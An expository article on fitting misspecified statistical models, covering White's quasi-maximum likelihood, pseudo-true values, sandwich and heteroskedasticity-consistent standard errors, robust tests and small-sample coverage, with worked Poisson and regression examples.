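# Using statistical models that are wrong: White's quasi-maximum likelihood and Buja and coauthors' models as approximations

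## What it means for a statistical model to be wrong

A statistical model uses probability to describe how a set of data could have arisen. Researchers fit models to estimate quantities they cannot observe directly, to predict new cases, and to judge how much chance could have affected their results. The standard theory behind these uses, much of which goes back to R. A. Fisher's papers of the 1920s, assumes that the model is correct except for a few unknown numbers, which are estimated from the data. Hardly any statisticians believe this of the models they use. Between 1980 and 1982, the econometrician Halbert White worked out what results the standard methods give when the model is wrong. Andreas Buja, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, and his coauthors took this further in two 2019 papers that treat regression models as approximations from the start.

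### Models, likelihood and standard errors

A probability distribution gives the values a quantity can take and how probable each is. Its mean is the long-run average. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the spread in the original units.

A statistical model is a family of distributions, and a parameter is a number that picks out one member of the family. For example, if each of 100 coin tosses lands heads with probability p, independently of the others, then each p between 0 and 1 gives a different distribution for the results, and the model is the set of all these distributions.

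Suppose 70 of the 100 tosses land heads. The likelihood of a given p is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data at that p, here p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰. (For measurements on a continuous scale, probability density replaces probability.) Maximum likelihood estimates p as the value where the likelihood peaks, which here is 0.7. The likelihood there is about 3,700 times the likelihood at p = 0.5. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks in the same place and turns a long product of small probabilities into a sum. The method is popular because it works for almost any family of distributions an analyst can write down, and this wide use makes its behaviour under a false model important.

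Another 100 tosses would give a somewhat different count. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over such imagined repetitions. For the coin it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of tosses, or about 0.046 here. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 0.61 to 0.79. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval built this way contains its target. The 95% figure for coverage depends on the model, because the standard error formula assumes that the tosses do not influence one another. If a tossing machine tends to repeat its last result, the estimates vary more than the formula implies, and the interval misses its target more than 5% of the time.

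A model is correctly specified if its family contains the distribution that produced the data. Otherwise it is misspecified, at least for the problem at hand, as Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, adds in *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026). Misspecification differs from ordinary estimation error. If the coin model is right and p is really 0.65, the estimate of 0.7 is off, but more tosses will tend to reduce the error. More data can't fix misspecification, because the family will still lack the true distribution. The rest of this text calls the family an analyst fits the *working model*, whether or not it contains the true distribution.

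If a model is correctly specified, then under fairly mild conditions the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true parameter value. Its errors approach a normal distribution, and it converges at least as fast as any other estimator that reaches the true value. Shalizi summarizes these textbook results in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a 2009 review of a book by White. Shalizi allows that a statistician may once have written down a completely correct model of this kind, or may yet do so, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this is common.

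### Three ways for a regression to go wrong

Most applied models are regressions, which relate a response, such as a person's pay, to one or more regressors, such as years of schooling. The central object is the conditional mean, the average response among cases with the same regressor values. In this example, it is the average pay of people with twelve years of schooling, of people with thirteen, and so on. The conditional mean exists whether or not any formula describes it.

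The commonest working model, the normal linear model, is

Y = β₀ + β₁X + error,

where Y is the response, X the regressor, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance at every value of X. The slope β₁ is then the difference in average response between cases one unit of X apart. Maximising the likelihood of this model over β₀ and β₁ amounts to choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data points, a procedure known as ordinary least squares.

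This one line of algebra makes three separate claims, and each can fail without the others.

- The mean can be wrong. Average pay might hardly change with schooling up to a certain point and climb steeply after it, so that no straight line passes through all the averages.
- The variance can be wrong. Pay might vary far more among graduates than among people who left school early. Statisticians call this heteroskedasticity.
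- The shape can be wrong. At any level of schooling a few people earn enormous amounts, which gives pay a long upper tail that a normal distribution lacks.

*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) explains how much the usual theory depends on each of the three claims. If the mean is linear and the variance is constant, the usual estimate of the squared standard error is right on average, even in small samples. If the errors are also normal, the usual tests and confidence intervals are exact. So non-normal errors alone do fairly limited damage, and a wrong variance assumption mainly makes the measures of uncertainty unreliable.

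When a model is wrong only about the variance or the shape, the averages still lie on a line, and β₁ is the slope of that line. If the model's mean is wrong because the averages lie on a curve, there is no true β₁ to estimate, but least squares still returns a number and a standard error.

Whether a model counts as wrong depends partly on what the analyst wants from it. A model can match the conditional mean exactly and get the rest of the distribution wrong, which may not matter to an analyst who needs only the mean.

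### Box's maxim and Cox's reply

George Box, a British statistician who worked at the University of Wisconsin, made the best-known remark on the subject, that all models are wrong but some are useful. Rick Wicklin of the software company SAS traced its history in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). The first half appears twice in a 1976 article. The whole sentence comes from an April 1978 conference talk, printed in 1979, and a 1987 textbook that Box wrote with Norman Draper made it famous.

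Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, uses "All models are wrong but some are useful" as a section heading, then argues for it with the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form is instructive because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought it pointless to ask whether such a model is true, because if truth means the whole truth the answer must be no. He asked instead whether the model is illuminating and useful.

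Box also explained why adding detail doesn't stop a model from being wrong. Suppose an analyst assumes normal errors and a critic objects that the tails may be heavy. The analyst can add a parameter for that, but the critic can then object that the distribution may be lopsided, that successive errors may be correlated, that the correlation may be more complicated than the form the analyst adds, and that the equation for the mean is open to doubt. Each addition requires another parameter, and extra parameters typically make the estimates less precise.

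In his 1976 article, Box told scientists to look for what is *importantly* wrong with a model, and not to worry about small errors while large ones remain. He recommended building the departures most likely to matter into the model, fitting it by classical methods such as maximum likelihood, studying the residuals, and revising it. He said much less about what can be learned from a fitted model that is still wrong.

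Chris Chatfield (1995) wrote in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* that analysts who estimate parameters as if they knew the form of the model implicitly assume that a true model exists, an idea many people would regard as a fiction. The British statistician David Cox replied in a published comment that it did not seem helpful just to call all models wrong, since "the very word model implies simplification and idealization." He thought it absurd to expect a few formulae to describe a complex physical or social system exactly. In his view, statistical models are much like other scientific models in that their purpose is to capture the important and stable aspects of a system.

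Buja and colleagues credit Box with the most famous expression of the idea but say they prefer to quote Cox. Both men accept that exact truth is unavailable, but neither remark helps an analyst interpret an estimated slope and its standard error. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, a shorter article by an overlapping group, Berk, Buja and colleagues (2019) complain that people recite Box's maxim and then interpret their results as if the model were correct.

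Knowing that a model is wrong leaves three questions unanswered. If no parameter value is the true one, what quantity are we estimating? How uncertain is the estimate, given that the usual standard error assumes the model is correct? And is the estimate useful, either for understanding how the variables are related or for predicting new cases?

### Two wrong models

Two small examples, simple enough to work out by hand, will carry these questions through what follows.

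In the first example, the data are counts, say the number of times each person in a large group visited a doctor last year. The true mean is 4 and the true variance is 12. The analyst fits a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate. It gives the count y the probability λʸe^(−λ)/y!, where λ (lambda) is the only parameter. Because λ is both the mean and the variance of the distribution, no value of λ can match both true values. Setting λ = 4, for example, gives the right mean but a third of the right variance.

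Counts like these arise easily, since any differences in how often people tend to need a doctor add to the spread. A Poisson model can also misstate the share of people with no visits. A negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and variance 12 puts 11% of people at zero visits, whereas a Poisson distribution with the same mean puts fewer than 2% there.

In the other example, the response has no randomness. X is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which means that it is equally likely to fall in any two stretches of the same length, and Y is exactly X squared. The analyst fits a straight line. This model gets the mean wrong, because the averages lie on a curve whose slope, 2X, rises from 0 at the left end to 2 at the right. A line through the curve's two endpoints is exact at both ends and too high by 0.25 in the middle. The line that touches the curve at X = 0.5 is exact there and too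 low by 0.25 at each end. Both lines have slope 1, and neither is the true line, because there isn't one. We discuss later which line least squares would choose and whether the choice would change if the values of X bunched together near one end.

### From Cox to Buja

Work on false models is older than Box's maxim. Buja and colleagues trace it to papers by Cox in 1962 and Friedhelm Eicker in 1963. Cox studied how to test one family of distributions against another when neither contains the other, which requires asking how an estimate from one family behaves if the other is true. Eicker studied least squares when the errors may have different variances.

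Two papers then studied what happens to an estimate as data accumulate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, took the Bayesian approach, which starts from a probability distribution over the parameter values and updates it as data come in. (This is Robert Berk, not the Richard Berk of *Assumption Lean Regression*.) When the model is correct, the updated distribution concentrates on the true value. Berk showed by example that under an incorrect model it may never converge to a limiting distribution. Peter Huber, in 1967, studied maximum likelihood and found very general conditions under which the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong.

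White developed this into a system. One of two articles from 1980 gave a standard error for least squares, now known as the sandwich estimator, that stays valid in large samples when the error variance is not constant. The other, which far fewer people read, contained the stronger result that the same standard error also stays valid when the model for the mean is wrong. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White extended the inquiry from least squares to maximum likelihood. He examined whether the estimator converges when the model is false, whether its limit means anything, whether its distribution is still approximately normal, and whether its behaviour can reveal that the model is false. White credits Berk and Huber as the first to consider convergence. His book *Estimation, Inference and Specification Analysis* (1994) completed the programme and extended it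 to dependent observations.

Buja's group came to the subject by accident while studying how to draw valid conclusions after using the data to select a model, a setting in which nobody should assume that the selected model is correct. As they recall in the first version of *Models as Approximations I* (2014), they compared the usual standard errors with others obtained by redrawing whole cases at random from the data and refitting the line each time. The two sets disagreed, and they wrote the paper after trying to find out why. In the sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), they extend the analysis from least squares to nearly every kind of regression, and hold that correct specification is an ideal while real analyses are misspecified to some degree. *Statistical Science* published the first part in 2019 with nine comments and a rejoinder.

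## Where maximum likelihood settles when the model is wrong

No Poisson distribution has mean 4 and variance 12. But if an analyst keeps collecting counts with that mean and variance and refitting a Poisson model, the estimate of λ soon stops moving much. To find where it settles, we need a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, and maximum likelihood implicitly uses one.

### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

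Write q(y) for the true probability (or density) of the value y, and f(y; θ) for the one that the working model gives it when the parameter is θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(θ) = E[log q(Y) − log f(Y; θ)],

where E is the average over the values of Y that the true distribution produces, and the logarithms are natural ones.

If a model gives a fair coin a 0.9 chance of heads, the log ratio of the true probability to the model's is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for heads and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the divergence is the average of these, 0.51. A single observation can favour the wrong distribution, as heads does here, but the average is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

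Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, warn against treating the divergence as an ordinary distance, because it changes if the two distributions swap places. If a coin really lands heads 90% of the time and the model says 50%, the divergence is 0.37. If the coin really lands heads 50% of the time and the model says 90%, it is 0.51. Because of the logarithm, the divergence is large when the model gives a small probability to something that happens often, and infinite when the model gives probability zero to something that can happen.

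The link with maximum likelihood takes a few lines of algebra, which Hansen (2019), in *Model Selection*, sets out. First, split the divergence in two:

KL(θ) = E[log q(Y)] − E[log f(Y; θ)].

The first term does not contain θ, so the θ that minimises the divergence is the one that maximises E[log f(Y; θ)]. Computing this expectation requires knowing the true distribution, but the data come from that distribution, so the average of log f(Yᵢ; θ) over the n observations estimates it. This average is the log-likelihood divided by n, so the same θ maximises both. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises an estimate of the divergence, up to an additive constant.

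Because the constant depends on the unknown q, maximising the likelihood finds the closest member of the family but does not show how close it is. A high maximum likelihood could mean that the model is good, or only that the data are easy to predict.

The θ that minimises the true divergence is the *pseudo-true value*. Statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimator a *quasi-maximum likelihood estimator*, or QMLE, when they do not assume that the working model is correct. The calculation is the same. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, calls the main difference philosophical, because the QMLE estimates the best member of the family rather than a true parameter value.

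### The Poisson example

For the doctor's visits, the log of the Poisson probability is Y log λ − λ − log Y!. The true mean of Y is 4, so averaging over the true distribution gives

4 log λ − λ − E[log Y!].

The last term does not involve λ. The slope of the rest is 4/λ − 1, which is positive below λ = 4, zero there and negative above. The pseudo-true value is therefore 4, the true mean. The variance of 12 never enters the calculation, and any other distribution of counts with mean 4 would have given the same answer. The same algebra on a sample, with the sample mean in place of 4, shows that the QMLE is the sample mean. (Poisson models belong to a group of models for which a wrong distribution still gives the right average, and a later section explains which ones do.)

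Moving λ from 4 to 5 raises the divergence by 0.107. With 1,000 people, the log-likelihood at 4 will exceed that at 5 by about 107, which is enough to rule out 5 decisively even though the model is false.

How far the best Poisson distribution is from the truth depends on more than the true mean. If the counts are negative binomial with mean 4 and variance 12, the divergence at λ = 4 is about 0.40. This means the true distribution gives each person's count a probability about 1.5 times as high as the best Poisson does, on a geometric average. Collecting more data brings the estimate closer to 4 but does not reduce this divergence.

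### White's convergence theorem

So far this identifies what the QMLE estimates but doesn't show that the QMLE converges to it. For any single θ, the law of large numbers guarantees that the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value as the sample grows. But the QMLE is the θ that maximizes the whole average log-likelihood curve, and the curve can converge at every θ while a bump keeps appearing at new values of θ and moving the maximum. The proof therefore needs uniform convergence, meaning that the largest gap between the curve and its expected value, over all θ, shrinks to zero.

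White gave conditions in 1982 under which it does:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- The parameter ranges over a closed and bounded set, so the estimate cannot drift off to infinity.
- The model's density changes continuously as the parameter changes.
- The size of the log density, whatever the parameter value, stays below some function of the data with a finite average. This excludes a model that gives zero probability to values that do occur.
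- Only one parameter value minimises the divergence.

Under these conditions the QMLE converges to the pseudo-true value with probability one. If the model is correct, the pseudo-true value is the true value, so the classical result is a special case. The theorem does not describe how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, which the next section covers. White also noted that the estimator may not converge to the quantity an analyst cares about.

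Much of this was already known. Berk proved in 1966 that the Bayesian's updated distribution is eventually confined to the parameter values with the smallest divergence, though White remarks that Berk mentioned the information-theoretic interpretation only in passing. Huber's theorem had covered maximum likelihood itself. Hirotugu Akaike connected likelihood and divergence in the 1973 paper that introduced the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing models. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019), in *The Akaike information criterion*, describe the criterion as an extension of the maximum likelihood principle.

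White combined these results, defining the estimator's target as the parameter value that minimizes the divergence. He gave up some of Huber's generality for conditions that are easier to check. These changes made the results usable for applied researchers, who seldom had reason to read Huber or Berk. Vuong (1983), in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, soon extended the results to models of a response given other variables.

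### The same data, two different targets

When a model is wrong, the target of estimation depends on the working model as well as on the world, whereas a correct model's target is simply a fact about the world.

Suppose the data are waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so many are short and a few are much longer. One analyst fits a normal distribution with its spread fixed and its centre m unknown. Apart from constants, the log density is −(y − m)²/2, so the best m is the mean, 1, which minimises the average squared distance to the data.

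A colleague prefers the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. Its log density is −|y − m| apart from constants, so the best m minimises the average absolute distance. Moving m slightly to the right increases its distance to every observation on its left and reduces its distance to every observation on its right, so the average is smallest when half the observations lie on each side. The best m is therefore the median of the true distribution, which is log 2, or about 0.69.

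With a million observations, the two analysts will report values very close to 1.00 and 0.69, and another million will not bring the values together. Both calculated correctly, but each used a symmetric model for lopsided data. When data are lopsided, different definitions of the centre give different values.

This disagreement disappears when the data are symmetric. Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates under Possibly Incorrect Models*, note that the pseudo-true value is the true centre if the truth is symmetric and the model, like the normal, is symmetric with a log density that is strictly concave in m (its graph bends downward everywhere).

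### When two values tie

The Cauchy distribution is also symmetric, but its log density is not concave. With unit scale, the log density is −log(1 + (y − m)²) apart from a constant. The penalty therefore grows quickly at first as y moves away from m, and then very slowly. It is 2.30 at a distance of 3 and only 3.61 at a distance of 6.

Now let the data be −3 or 3 with equal probability. The mean is 0, and so is the centre of symmetry. A normal model would put m there. Under the Cauchy model, m = 0 misses every observation by 3, at an average cost of 2.30. Moving m to 3 fits half the data exactly and misses the other half by 6, at an average cost of 1.81, which is better. The exact answer comes from minimising the product

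(1 + (3 − m)²)(1 + (3 + m)²) = m⁴ − 16m² + 100.

The slope of the product, 4m³ − 32m, is zero at m = 0 and m = ±√8. The product is 100 at m = 0 and 36 at m = ±√8, so two Cauchy distributions tie for closest, centred at about −2.83 and 2.83, and White's uniqueness condition fails.

The estimator then settles near whichever value the sample happens to favour. With 55 threes and 45 minus threes, the estimate is close to 2.83, and the next sample may well put it near −2.83. Each extra 3 multiplies the likelihood of 2.83 relative to −2.83 by about 34. An excess of ten threes is quite ordinary in 100 observations, yet it favours 2.83 by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵. A researcher looking at one sample would therefore see overwhelming evidence for one of two values that are in fact equally good.

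Berk's 1966 example of a Bayesian analysis that never settles is of the same kind. As Esponda and Pouzo present it, the coin is fair, but the analyst allows only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. The two values have equal divergence from the truth. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by three, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. The walk keeps returning to arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the analyst swings for ever between near-certainty that the chance is 25% and near-certainty that it is 75%, whatever the starting beliefs.

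When a model has two pseudo-true values, averaging them doesn't help. Bunke and Milhaud study a normal model whose variance depends on its mean, with one positive and one negative pseudo-true value. As the sample grows, the maximum likelihood estimate gets closer to one or the other, each about half the time. The posterior mean keeps coming arbitrarily close to every point between them, including points that fit worse than either pseudo-true value.

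Exact ties must be rare in practice. Near ties are more worrying. If 3 came up 51% of the time, the positive value would be the unique best one and White's theorem would apply, but in samples of 100 the estimate would still be negative about four times in ten.

### Closest by what standard?

So far, "closest" has meant closest in average log probability. Maximum likelihood uses that standard, but the analyst may need a different one. Suppose a health service wants to know what share of people never see a doctor. If the counts are negative binomial, the closest Poisson distribution, with λ = 4, badly understates that share, as we saw earlier. A Poisson distribution with λ = 2.2 would get the share right, but its mean would be far too low. The closest Poisson distribution would also mislead someone planning services for heavy users. About 3.9% of people make 12 or more visits, but under that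 distribution only 0.09% would.

In *Discussion*, a comment on the 2019 papers by Buja's group, the economist Dalia Ghanem and the statistician Todd Kuffner raise a version of this problem for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if the expected penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability. Two proper rules are minus the log of the probability given to what happened and the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (coded 0 or 1). If the model is correct, every proper rule leads to the same parameter value in the long run, and Ghanem and Kuffner recommend maximum likelihood even to a forecaster who will be judged by another rule. If the model is wrong, different rules generally lead to different best approximations. They cite a 2016 article by Graham Elliott,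 Ghanem and Fabian Krüger, who found exceptions only under restrictive conditions, including a symmetric distribution of the regressors.

In a small example, two equally large groups have a 1% and a 50% chance of some event. The working model has one parameter, the chance in the low-risk group, and assumes that the chance in the other group is exactly 40 percentage points higher. The true gap is 49 points, so the model can't fit both groups. Fitting by squared error gives 5.5% and 45.5%, which splits the error evenly. Fitting by the log score gives 1.5% and 41.5%, which puts nearly all of the error on the high-risk group. An insurer setting premiums for the low-risk group would much prefer the log score's answer, while someone planning capacity for the high-risk group would prefer the squared-error answer.

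Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2019), in their rejoinder to the comments on *Models as Approximations*, explain why proper scoring rules can lead to different parameter values when the model is wrong. Each proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome weights the gaps between outcomes and forecasts in its own way. For squared error, the weight is the same at every forecast q. For the log score, it is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at q = 0.01 as at q = 0.5. If the model is correct, the gaps average zero at every value of the regressors, so the weights make no difference. If it is wrong, the weighted gaps cancel only on average across the regressors, and changing the weights changes the parameter value at which they cancel.

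Buja and colleagues check for misspecification by fitting the same model under two proper scoring rules. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the model is misspecified. Matching estimates don't show that the model is correct, because a wrong model can give the same estimates under both rules in the restrictive conditions that Elliott and his coauthors identified.

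## Standard errors and tests that allow for a wrong model

The Poisson model's QMLE approaches 4 as the sample grows, but an analyst with 100 people might get 3.7 from one sample and 4.4 from the next. Software usually calculates the standard error for a Poisson model by assuming that the variance of the counts equals their mean. In our example the variance is three times the mean, so the reported standard error is too small. To correct it, we need a formula for the variance of the QMLE that holds whether or not the model is right.

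### The sandwich formula

The *score* of an observation Y, written s(Y; θ), is the slope of log f(Y; θ) as θ changes. If the score is positive, a slightly larger θ would make that observation more probable. The log-likelihood peaks at the QMLE, θ̂, so the scores of all the observations add up to zero there.

Let θ* be the pseudo-true value. In a large sample θ̂ is close to θ*, and we can replace the curve of the summed scores with its tangent line at θ* (a first-order Taylor expansion):

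0 = Σ s(Yᵢ; θ̂) ≈ Σ s(Yᵢ; θ*) + (θ̂ − θ*) Σ s′(Yᵢ; θ*),

where s′ is the slope of the score, the second derivative of the log probability. Solving for θ̂ − θ* and multiplying by √n gives

√n(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ −[Σ s(Yᵢ; θ*)/√n] ÷ [Σ s′(Yᵢ; θ*)/n].

The denominator is an average, so it converges to its expected value, A = E[s′(Y; θ*)]. In the numerator, the scores have mean zero under the true distribution, because θ* is where the expected log-likelihood peaks, and the slope at a peak is zero. By the central limit theorem, the numerator is approximately normal with variance B, the variance of a single score. Dividing by A divides the variance by A². In large samples the QMLE is therefore roughly normal around θ*, with variance

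A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

With one parameter, this is B/(nA²). With several, A and B are matrices and the order of multiplication matters. Geyer, whose derivation this follows, compares B to ham between two pieces of bread, which explains the name *sandwich*. To estimate the variance, an analyst replaces A and B with averages over the sample, computed at θ̂.

The textbook formula is shorter. It uses −A⁻¹/n, with no B at all. (A is negative at a peak, so the result is positive.) The shortcut works because a model's probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their total has a derivative of zero. The derivative of f is s × f, so

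Σ s(y; θ) f(y; θ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible values y. Differentiating again gives

Σ [s′(y; θ) + s(y; θ)²] f(y; θ) = 0.

Under the model's own distribution, then, the average squared score equals minus the average slope of the score. If the data come from the model at θ*, these averages are B and A, so B = −A and A⁻¹BA⁻¹ simplifies to −A⁻¹. The equation B = −A is the *information matrix equality*, and the common value of B and −A is the *Fisher information*.

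If the data come from some other distribution, A and B are averages over that distribution, and nothing forces them to match.

### The Poisson example

For a Poisson model the score is Y/λ − 1 and its slope is −Y/λ². At λ = 4, with a true mean of 4 and a true variance of 12,

- A = −4/16 = −1/4
- B = 12/16 = 3/4.

The sandwich gives 4 × 3/4 × 4 = 12, so the true variance of the estimate is 12/n. The usual formula gives 4/n. With 100 people the standard errors are 0.35 and 0.20. (Some programs use 1/B in place of −1/A, which is equally legitimate when the model is right. Here it gives 0.12, which is worse still.)

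The usual nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.20 on each side of the estimate. This is only 1.13 true standard errors, so the interval covers the pseudo-true value about 74% of the time. More data does not improve coverage. With 10,000 people, the two standard errors are 0.020 and 0.035, and coverage is still 74%. If the true variance were instead 2, the usual interval would be too wide and would cover the pseudo-true value more than 99% of the time.

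When we estimate A and B from the sample, the sandwich variance simplifies to the sample variance divided by n. This is the ordinary squared standard error of a mean, which doesn't assume a Poisson distribution. The general formula also corrects standard errors in models where it doesn't simplify this way. It changes the width of the confidence interval but not its centre, so it does not improve the Poisson model's estimate of the share of people who never see a doctor. Freedman's objection to robust standard errors, discussed later, starts from this point.

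### Robust tests

There are three standard ways to test a hypothesis about a parameter. The Wald test measures how many standard errors separate the estimate from the hypothesised value. The score test, which economists call the Lagrange multiplier test, uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the hypothesised value, which should be close to zero if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood-ratio test uses the drop in log-likelihood between the estimate and the hypothesised value. White showed in 1982 that all three are invalid when the model is misspecified, and gave more general statistics to replace them.

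Suppose a sample of 100 has mean 4.5 and variance 12, and the analyst tests whether λ equals its pseudo-true value, 4. The usual Wald, score and likelihood-ratio tests all reject at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.018, 0.012 and 0.014. The robust Wald test uses the sandwich standard error, which puts the estimate 1.44 standard errors from 4 and gives a p-value of 0.15. The robust score test, which estimates the variance of the scores from the scores themselves, also gives 0.15.

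The usual likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level rejects λ = 4 about 26% of the time. In large samples its statistic is three times as large as it should be, because the true variance is three times the model's. With one parameter, an analyst could estimate that ratio and divide the statistic by it. With several parameters, the inflation differs from one combination of parameters to another, so no single divisor works. The robust Wald and score statistics avoid the problem because they use the sandwich variance.

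### The information matrix test

White also used the information matrix equality to check the model. If the model is correct, the average squared score and the average slope of the score should add up to roughly zero in the sample. If the sum is further from zero than chance would explain, the model is wrong.

For the Poisson model, the sum of the two averages at the QMLE is

(sample variance − sample mean)/(sample mean)².

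The test therefore compares the variance with the mean, which is a sensible check anyway. If the Poisson model is right, the ratio of sample variance to sample mean is close to 1, with a standard deviation of about √(2/n), or 0.14 for 100 people. A ratio of 3 is about 14 standard deviations above 1.

A model can pass this test and still be badly wrong. Suppose half the population makes two visits a year and the other half makes six. The mean and the variance are both 4, so the equality holds and the test has nothing to detect. Yet the best Poisson distribution gives a 20% chance to four visits, which nobody makes. The usual standard error is still right in this case. The test checks whether the usual standard errors can be trusted, which is a narrower question than whether the model is correct.

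The information matrix test is less reliable with many parameters. Ten parameters give 55 comparisons between A and B, and later simulations found that the test often rejects correct models at far too high a rate in samples of ordinary size. Joel Horowitz showed in 1994 that critical values from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates data from the fitted model, largely correct this problem.

Hansen (2025), in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, advises against switching to robust standard errors only when such a test rejects, because procedures that pick a method after a preliminary test generally behave poorly in finite samples. In the Poisson example, if the true variance is 1.28 times the mean, the test fails to reject in about half of all samples of 100, while the usual interval covers only about 92% of the time.

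### Regression and the HC family

White's 1980 article in *Econometrica* applied the idea to least squares. For a regression with one regressor, the two estimates of the variance of the slope are

- usual: σ̂²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²
- robust: Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²eᵢ²/[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]².

Here eᵢ is the residual of case i, its vertical distance from the fitted line, and σ̂² is the estimate of the error variance, which the model assumes is constant. The robust formula weights each squared residual more heavily the farther the case is from the average x. The analyst does not need to work out how the error variance changes with x. One residual provides almost no information about the variance at its own x, but the formula requires only a weighted average of these variances, which can be estimated well from a large sample.

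The usual standard error can be too small or too large. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1, with 100 cases at each value. If the error variance is 4 at the two ends and 1 in the middle, the usual formula averages these to 3 and gives a standard error of 0.12 for the slope, when the true value is 0.14. If the variance is 1 at the ends and 4 in the middle, the usual formula gives 0.10, when the true value is 0.07. *Models as Approximations I* shows that in theory the usual and true standard errors can differ by any factor in either direction.

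The robust formula has its own bias. Least squares pulls the line towards the data, so residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors, especially for cases with unusual x values. The *leverage* h of a case, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the case pulls the line towards itself. Econometricians have proposed several corrections, labelled HC for "heteroskedasticity-consistent":

| Variant | Used in place of e² | Origin |
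|---|---|---|
| HC0 | e² | Eicker, Huber, White |
| HC1 | e² × n/(n − k), for k coefficients | Hinkley (1977) |
| HC2 | e²/(1 − h) | MacKinnon and White (1985) |
| HC3 | e²/(1 − h)² | the jackknife, also from MacKinnon and White |

HC1 became very common in applied economics because the statistics package Stata made it the default robust option. HC2 is exactly unbiased if the error variance is constant. HC3 is the sum of the squared changes in the slope when each case is deleted in turn and the line is refitted.

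### Few informative cases

All of this theory is about large samples, and a sample with many cases can still be effectively small. Imbens and Kolesár (2016), in *Robust Standard Errors in Small Samples*, simulated a million data sets of 30 cases each, three treated and 27 control, with normal errors. The regression slope is the difference between the two group means. The errors in the treated group had a standard deviation of 1, and the table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for three control-group standard deviations.

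| Standard error | Control SD 0.5 | Control SD 1 | Control SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 72.5% | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| HC0 | 76.8% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| HC2 | 82.5% | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| HC3 | 87.2% | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| HC2, Bell–McCaffrey | 94.7% | 97.0% | 99.1% |

When the two groups have the same standard deviation, the usual interval has nearly the right coverage, while the HC0 interval misses the true difference one time in five. HC0 estimates the variance of the treated group from only three residuals, and an estimate from so few is often much too small. The usual formula pools all 30 residuals, which is appropriate when the variances are equal.

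HC2 removes the bias in this design, but its intervals still cover the true value too rarely. An estimate from three cases is very noisy, and 1.96 is too small a multiplier for a noisy standard error. In 2002, Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed taking the multiplier from a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The degrees of freedom, which set how heavy the tails are, depend on how the regressors are distributed. This design has 2.5 degrees of freedom, where a standard t-test would use 28, and the multiplier is about 3.6. With 15 cases in each group, the method also gives 28 degrees of freedom, and every method in the table works well.

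The correction was designed for normal errors. When Imbens and Kolesár repeated the unbalanced experiment with strongly skewed errors, coverage at a control SD of 0.5 fell to 67% for HC0 and 87% for the Bell–McCaffrey interval.

Hansen studied clustered data, such as pupils within schools, where errors may be correlated within a cluster. The usual robust formula for such data allows this correlation but assumes that the clusters are independent of each other. Hansen proved that the worst-case coverage of the resulting confidence interval is zero, even with normal errors and however many clusters there are. The bad cases arise when one cluster contains nearly all the variation in the regressor. With a multiplier of 1.96, an interval from Hansen's version of the jackknife, which deletes one cluster at a time, covers the true value at least 70% of the time. This guarantee assumes normal errors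 and a correct model for the mean, so it does not extend to a line fitted to a curve.

One set of simulations used six clusters of ten cases, a skewed regressor and unequal error variances. The usual cluster-robust interval covered 57% of the time, the jackknife interval 89%, and the jackknife with an adjusted t multiplier 93%. With 100 clusters the figures were 76%, 90% and 95%. In another design, the regressor took an unusual value for only three cases, and the usual interval covered 70% of the time with 60 cases but only 59% with 1,000. The extra cases gave no information about the average response at that unusual value. A sample of 1,000 therefore does not make the usual interval reliable when only three cases are treated.

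### The price of robustness

Göran Kauermann and Raymond Carroll showed in 2001 that the sandwich estimate of the variance is often far more variable than the usual one, even when the model is correct. They regarded this extra variability as an inherent drawback of the method, accepted in exchange for validity when the model is wrong.

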